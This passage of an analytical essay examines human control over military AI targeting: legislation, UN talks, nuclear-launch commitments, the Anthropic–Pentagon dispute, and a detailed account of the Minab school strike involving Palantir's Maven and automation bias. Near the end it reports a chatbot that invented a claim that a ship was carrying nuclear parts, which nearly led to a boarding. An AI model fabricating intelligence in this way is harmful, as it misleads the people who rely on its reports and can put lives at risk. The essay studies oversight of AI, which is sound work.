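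Wondrasek concludes that people will move from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. The quoted words don't establish this, because an "action" could also mean pointing a camera or requesting a satellite image. American commanders have continued to promise the opposite. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Commanders who spoke to Task & Purpose for *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* similarly distinguished between AI supporting the sequence that leads to a strike and AI controlling it. There's no way to tell whether the new manual is consistent with these assurances without seeing it.

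### What Congress might add

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would put parts of the directive into law. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) explains that the bill keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgment but adds more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and keep a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

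The record-keeping may be the most useful part. A database of near misses would show how often people catch errors and which kinds they miss. Records of the software's reasoning could also give reviewers some of the feedback they lack, but only if someone finds out what the target really was.

The requirement to allow intervention is harder to apply when an enemy is jamming a drone's radio. How it applies will depend largely on whether lawmakers require operators to keep control until the last second or only until the drone loses contact.

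Senator Mark Kelly's provision seems too weak to stop the Pentagon from removing people from the sequence that leads to a strike, though O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that it would. A commander who launches a fully autonomous weapon can bear "ultimate human responsibility" for it without seeing the target. Liang notes that the committee, in its text, largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The separate July 2026 bill would be more restrictive because it requires human oversight or approval.

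The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, but it addresses the gap in the directive. It would require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, including software that develops targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A final law that combined this scope with the Senate's record-keeping would improve on either bill. Liang considered final passage of the new rules uncertain.

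Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the airplane experiments, oversaw the 2023 update of the directive as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision, because the military wants weapons that work reliably. But he thought Congress could help by writing the central role of human decisions into law. A law would at least be harder to change in private than a directive.

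### UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN's 2023 *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding agreement by 2026. Government experts were still negotiating a draft text in 2025, and as of September 2026 there was no treaty, according to Wondrasek. About 60 countries have endorsed a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

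The talks under the convention work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly can decide by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for additional consultations in New York, but a majority there cannot bind the countries that object. Governments also disagree on what to regulate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

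The International Committee of the Red Cross has made a proposal that would avoid some of these arguments. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on how long, how widely and in what situations they may operate. These limits would reduce how much can change between the human decision and the strike. A commander can predict what a drone will encounter far better if it may search one square kilometer for five minutes than if it may search 314 square kilometers for an hour.

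### Promises about nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises, with no inspections to verify them.

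The written American commitment to human control of nuclear weapons may have weakened. NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance," which appears to include the White House framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from nuclear decisions. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no replacement, though the president also ordered a classified annex. Wondrasek writes that successive administrations have insisted on human control, so the loss of this rule does not show that anyone plans to automate a launch.

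The Senate committee's bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Liang points out that it does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. As described, the bill is also narrower than the 2024 framework, because it would let a president act on a warning that only AI had assessed.

### The case for more automation

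The argument is strongest for missile defense. Suppose a missile skims the sea at 300 meters per second and appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometers away. The crew have 90 seconds to detect it, decide what it is and shoot it down. If it flies three times as fast, they have 30 seconds.

Large attacks make it harder for people to approve every shot. If 100 drones arrive over five minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the defenders need at least four operators working without a pause. If all 100 arrive within one minute, they need 17. A base could in principle train and pay that many people, but they would also have to avoid approving the same shot twice or missing a drone. Supervised automatic fire seems clearly better here, as long as few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. The directive already exempts such defenses from senior review, so the need for them is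 little reason to loosen it.

Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has approved, because otherwise an enemy could use a radio transmitter to defeat any drone that relies on a radio link. It is a much weaker reason to let the drone choose a new target, since the drone could abandon the attack instead. Both sides in Ukraine also use drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range, so a commander who wants to hit something farther away must still choose between autonomy and losing the target.

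Some officials also argue that rivals will automate regardless. The White House accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," and Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Faster enemy weapons leave less time for defense. But an enemy's recklessness doesn't improve American software's ability to recognize a hospital, and it doesn't justify rushing a strike planned three days ahead.

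### The case against

Much of the case against more automation concerns repeated errors, deception and unfamiliar situations. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and veteran, adds a diplomatic risk in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. If an American autonomous weapon killed allied soldiers or civilians in a host country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. Knowing this, an enemy might trick a hastily built system into causing such an incident.

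This changes the decision about when to pause. A wrong strike can lead to the loss of a base as well as deaths, and it is more likely when somebody is trying to cause it. Past error rates are then a poor guide, because they come mostly from situations where nobody had yet discovered the weakness.

Some people also object to automation on moral grounds, regardless of error rates. In his May 2026 encyclical, Pope Leo XIV wrote that people may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Someone who accepts this would want a person to decide even if the machine made fewer mistakes. This is a serious position, but it does not support the claim that the person will prevent more failures. It also leaves the defenders of a ship under missile attack with a hard choice if an automated system could respond faster than a person.

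Some procedures can make human approval more useful than a quick signature. Wondrasek describes a proposal by Eli Talbert to keep the analysts who find targets separate from the commanders who authorize strikes. The software would hide its confidence level until an analyst had recorded a judgment, and the analyst would have to write one sentence explaining that judgment. This resembles the airplane experiments, in which people answered before they saw any advice. These steps would add little delay to planned strikes, but missile defense does not leave enough time to write even one sentence.

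### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was partly about whether current models are good enough for these jobs. In January, Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic would not remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Amodei considered frontier AI "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to help improve its reliability through joint research, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

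In response, the Pentagon's spokesman said that it had no wish to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a company deciding which lawful uses to allow, but it did not claim that the models were reliable. In February and March, it took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic. The official who later spoke to NOTUS put responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself."

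NSPM-11 made this position policy by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links the memorandum to the dispute. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would create a new way for it to fail, but who controls a model does not affect how often the model is wrong.

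Amodei's caution about reliability fits the uneven test results for general models, which can diagnose rare diseases but also misread their own experiments. It applies less well to autonomous weapons as a whole, since the Phalanx and the Harpy work without a language model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its reputation for safety, and the Pentagon has an interest in avoiding limits on its choices, so neither side's claims should settle the question.

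The directive already describes the kind of tests that could settle the question, held in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's testing office would be the natural choice to run them. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

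## People in the information network: the Minab school strike

An officer who approves a strike sees only what other people have put in the target folder. Someone took the photographs, someone labeled the building a depot, and someone entered it in a database. Others should update the entry when the building changes, vet it before a strike, and pass on any doubts to a person who can act on them. Most of these people never approve a strike, and some finish their work years before the strike.

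Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that automation succeeds where institutions keep the data consistent and the goals clear, and that such institutions are much more common in business than in war. An online shop can rely on its sales records because every purchase updates them. But when an enemy moves out of a building, the military's record stays the same until a person notices and changes it. So the more an armed force automates the use of its records, the more it depends on the people who maintain them.

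In the case of a school in Minab, in southern Iran, nobody corrected the record for at least seven years.

### The attack

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, has collected accounts from survivors, parents and Iranian media. Teachers had just started sending children home because of the war, and many parents said they had half an hour or less to fetch them. A teacher who survived said the first explosion came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved some of the children to a prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that area.

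Most published death tolls range from 156 to 168. Iranian authorities first announced 168, and Amnesty International (2026) used the same figure in March. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered it to 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. A few reports give higher totals, such as the 175 in The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. The figures of 156 and 157 are probably the most accurate, because they come from identifying individual victims, many of them through DNA tests.

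The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters in March that he thought Iran had carried out the strike. But American officials told the New York Times that an inquiry had found the United States responsible, as Klare notes. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

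The missile apparently hit the building that people had selected, rather than missing a military target next door, so the error lay in what they believed about the building. Amnesty International found direct hits on the school building and on 12 other structures in the adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Anzalone (2026) explains in *UN Report* that a UN fact-finding mission also rejected the idea that the United States had hit the school by accident while attacking the base.

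### How a school stayed on file as a military site

The school building was once part of the base. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes the fullest account of what followed, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026. Builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

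American databases nevertheless continued to list the whole compound as military. Such entries are mainly the work of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the target data, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and interprets satellite imagery. A former senior defense official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight. After that, an entry may go unchecked until commanders consider a strike.

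Intelligence officers should check old data against newer imagery, according to The New York Times (2026). But Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. The Minab base belonged to the Guard Corps' navy, so officers were more likely to neglect its entry.

The database is easy to neglect. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, says the database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. So the Pentagon had general warnings about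 old data well before the war with Iran.

An analyst also noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, and the analyst's remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. Bloomberg published this in June 2026. The Los Angeles Times account matches it but is probably based on the same reporting, so it adds little confirmation.

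The 2019 analyst noticed that an old explanation no longer fitted, which is the part of the job that defenders of human judgment value most. The observation had no effect because the tool that held it wasn't connected to the right system. It isn't publicly known whether the analyst knew this or tried to reach anyone directly.

Staff later examined the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder. Senator Tim Kaine complained to Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter of July 24 that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). Such a review can be worse than none if reviewers only confirm that an entry matches the file behind it, because they attach a recent date to an old judgment and give the next person more reason to trust it.

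In his letter, Kaine also asks why the school stayed on the list after "American intelligence warned that it should be removed." This goes further than the press reports, which describe one analyst's remarks about changes at the site. It is unclear whether the analyst identified a school or recommended taking the site off the list. No one has reported that the commander who approved the strike knew how old the information was.

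Outdated imagery only partly explains the strike. According to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder, the planners' imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had its own walls, entrances and soccer pitch. Unless the military's pictures were much worse than the commercial ones, a careful look at the old imagery should have raised doubts. A newer photograph would have helped only if somebody had checked whether it showed a school.

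The layout of the site may have made that question less likely. Twelve of the 13 structures Amnesty identified were in a military base less than 100 yards from the school. A reviewer who asked whether the site was a Guard Corps compound would have been right to answer yes for nearly all of it. According to The Washington Post (2026), officials had the wrong intelligence and thought the school was an arms depot. This closely resembles the warehouse example, except that in Minab the people who kept the records identified the building, and software then relied on their identification.

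### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping. Maven can also suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them, taking into account the fuel and munitions each would need. Work on target lists that once took hours now takes minutes.

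According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven therefore seems to have taken the site's military status from the existing record and given it a high priority, rather than finding the school or classifying it as military itself. An officer could easily have read the recommendation as a sign that the intelligence was good, although a high rank may mean only that a site would be important *if* the record were correct.

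US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for extra confirmation. Speed mattered mainly because it weakened the last checks before the strike. It does little to explain the original error, because analysts had years, mostly in peacetime, to correct the entry.

Accounts differ on how much a language model contributed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents, and writes that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites already on file. The two accounts may describe different parts of the software. Public evidence does not establish whether Claude had any part in choosing the school.

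Officials told Bloomberg that some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. If the officials are right, the users took the absence of an alert as evidence that the entry was sound. This would be automation bias by omission, which experiments on military decisions have hardly tested. The mistake is easy to make because a program that checks a record and finds nothing wrong can look the same as one that doesn't check.

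### Competing explanations

In March 2026, less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. Analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti adds that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that AI would probably not have made the same error because it can take in far more information than people can.

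Later reporting confirmed the first part of this account, that the record was wrong and people had failed to correct it. The second part compares the analysts with an AI system that nobody appears to have used for the purpose. Software could have searched for the school's website, but the software the planners had recommended the location as a target. Albergotti also concluded that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong," which was premature because the Pentagon's inquiry had barely begun.

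Bloomberg's report in September relied on officials involved in that inquiry, which the Pentagon has not published. According to Torpey, they described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, and too much reliance on Maven at Central Command. These sources were probably better placed than Albergotti's to know what investigators had found. But they were also anonymous, and we can't tell how much weight investigators gave each failure. An official might have reason to stress the software, since that moves attention away from commanders.

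A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the information it puts into Maven. Palantir has an obvious interest in this position, but it is plausible. It does not settle whether the company's training or the design of the screen led users to expect a check that did not exist. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, so the company was in a good position to learn what users believed.

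These explanations conflict less than the headlines about them. If the record had been correct, there would have been no strike on the school, whatever Maven recommended. Without Maven, planners might well have used the same wrong record, but they could not have expected software to catch the error, and a slower process might have produced a shorter target list for the first day. The bad record was thus a necessary cause, and reliance on Maven probably removed one of the chances to discover it.

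Whether this counts as a human error or an AI error is partly a matter of wording. An officer who trusts a program too much has made a human error that would not have happened without the program. The distinction still matters for deciding what to fix. Better records are the remedy if the strike was only a database failure, but if over-reliance also contributed, the armed forces also need to tell users exactly what the software does not check.

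Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but may be safer overall. There is little evidence of such a benefit in targeting. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after the AI was introduced. These findings don't prove that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may have changed too, but they are a reason not to assume that AI makes targeting safer.

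The UN mission judged the strike more harshly than any of these accounts. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, as AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. It had written to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev, so it reached this conclusion without the Pentagon's internal records.

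Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and Bloomberg's account contains evidence both for and against it. Users who believed that Maven would flag stale records may not have been aware of a serious risk from this target. But senior officials had known for years that the databases contained old entries, and still chose to hit 1,000 targets in a day. The mission's finding concerns the conduct of the United States as a state, and does not identify an officer who knew that children were in the building.

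### Where a person could have stopped it

By all public accounts, a person made the decision to strike. Cooper has said that people always make the final call on targets. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had done so at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Neither statement is proof, and the Pentagon's inquiry may find otherwise. But if Cooper and Petraeus are right, the strike happened with a human in the loop.

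Several people before that one also had a chance to prevent it.

| Stage | Who could have acted | What they needed to know | What reportedly happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 to 2017 | Analysts who maintained the entry | That a wall now separated the building from the base | The entry stayed military |
| 2019 | The analyst who noticed the change | How to get a correction into the official database | The note stayed in a separate tool |
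| Later reviews | Staff who revalidated the target | What the 2019 note contained, or what newer images showed | They left the entry as it was |
| Planning for the first day | Intelligence staff asked to vet targets | That the evidence was old | It is unclear whether anyone asked them |
| Last 24 to 48 hours | Reviewers of the final list | How the site had changed since its first identification | They did not remove it |
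| Before launch | Specialists in civilian harm | That this site needed a closer look | None of them reviewed it |
| Final approval | The commander | That anybody doubted the entry | The strike went ahead |

The best chance to prevent the strike was probably in 2019, when the analyst had the decisive information and there was no time pressure. Passing that information on required a link between two systems, or a rule that a doubt about a target must reach whoever owns its entry, and neither existed. Kaine asks the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for reporting such concerns and for reviewing a target afterwards. If analysts can only write remarks in a tool that target planners never see, the failure in Minab was close to inevitable once the first entry became outdated.

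Vetting would have been the next good opportunity to catch the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this optional step on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but whether that review included formal vetting is unknown. A rule making vetting mandatory might have saved the school if nobody vetted it, but would have achieved nothing if somebody did and relied on the same entry and pictures.

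Reviewers normally recheck each target in the last two days before a strike. According to Albergotti's sources, a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would have asked for computer vision software to compare images of the site from different dates. The software is good at detecting changes that people overlook, but it is run only after a person has spotted something odd. A reviewer who had only outdated information, and no older and newer images side by side, had little reason to request the comparison. Running it on every fixed target would have avoided this problem.

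Specialists in protecting civilians might have asked different questions from the start. But the Defense Department's civilian-protection staff had fallen by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Ten people working eight-hour days could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a little over six days, while one person would need about three months. Half an hour is ample time to look up a site on a public map, so the old team would probably have had a fair chance of finding the school if commanders had given it the target list in advance.

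Israel could have been another independent source, since it was fighting the same war and had its own intelligence on Iran. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post that nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military. We don't know whether Israel's records were any better.

The commander was the person least able to catch the error. The building was one entry among more than a thousand, and it would have looked routine because it appeared to have been revalidated for years and Maven had recommended it. More time to review the entry would have helped little, because a reviewer cannot find an error by comparing a record with itself. The commander needed to learn from another source that the building was now a school, or at least to be warned that nobody had verified its use for years. With either, reconsidering the target would have taken only ordinary judgment.

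After the first missile landed, human review could not have saved the children in the prayer room, because the second hit less than a minute later.

We can't estimate from this one strike how often reviewers catch errors without also knowing how many targets they rejected, and why. They may have removed other schools and hospitals from the same list, and nobody outside the military would hear about those. Albergotti's experts say the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, which suggests that the process does respond to correct information.

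### Changes since the strike

Most of the reported changes add software. Palantir has given Maven new features that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work who spoke to Bloomberg. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already, but there are no public figures on how many they caught or missed, or how often they raised false alarms. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder presents as a step towards automated checking.

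Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This seems an excellent idea for a case like Minab, because the map data come from outside the military's databases and can expose errors that those databases share. Software can also check thousands of sites without tiring. In war, however, an enemy could list a barracks as a school, and a clinic that opened last month may not be on any map. Both problems are manageable if people treat a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely and do not take a match as proof that the site is military.

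The new features could also lead users to check records even less. Some reportedly trusted Maven to find stale records when it had no such function, and now that it has one, they have a better reason to trust it. Exercises could include planted outdated entries, such as the original Minab entry, to measure how often people still check for themselves when the software raises no alert.

Using AI to gather or assess intelligence can also introduce new errors into the network. In a separate case that Torpey mentions, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. At Minab, the false information was an outdated record, which a search for changes could have exposed. The claim about the ship had never been true, so the useful check would have been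 to ask where it came from.

The public record shows much less change for the people who maintain the data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the current system, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If software flags ten thousand doubtful entries, the military will need analysts who can investigate them.

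Congress has mostly asked for information. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March about Maven's role in identifying the school, and received no public answer. In July, lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months, but it was still unpublished in late October.

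At the congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that AI could propose targets faster than people could authenticate them, and that human approval might not be enough. The Minab strike supports the warning about human approval more clearly than the one about speed, because the record had been wrong for years before anyone was under time pressure.

The bills before Congress would not necessarily have saved the school either. The July 2026 proposal's rule about non-AI sources covers only AI-generated targets, and people had put this one on file long before Maven ranked it. Even if the target had counted as AI-generated, the outdated entry in the Defense Intelligence Agency's database was a non-AI source and would have confirmed it. A rule written with Minab in mind would require current evidence of a building's use from a source independent of the original entry. It would also have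 to cover software like Maven, which falls outside Directive 3000.09 because it is not a weapon, and let analysts suspend a target as soon as they doubt it.
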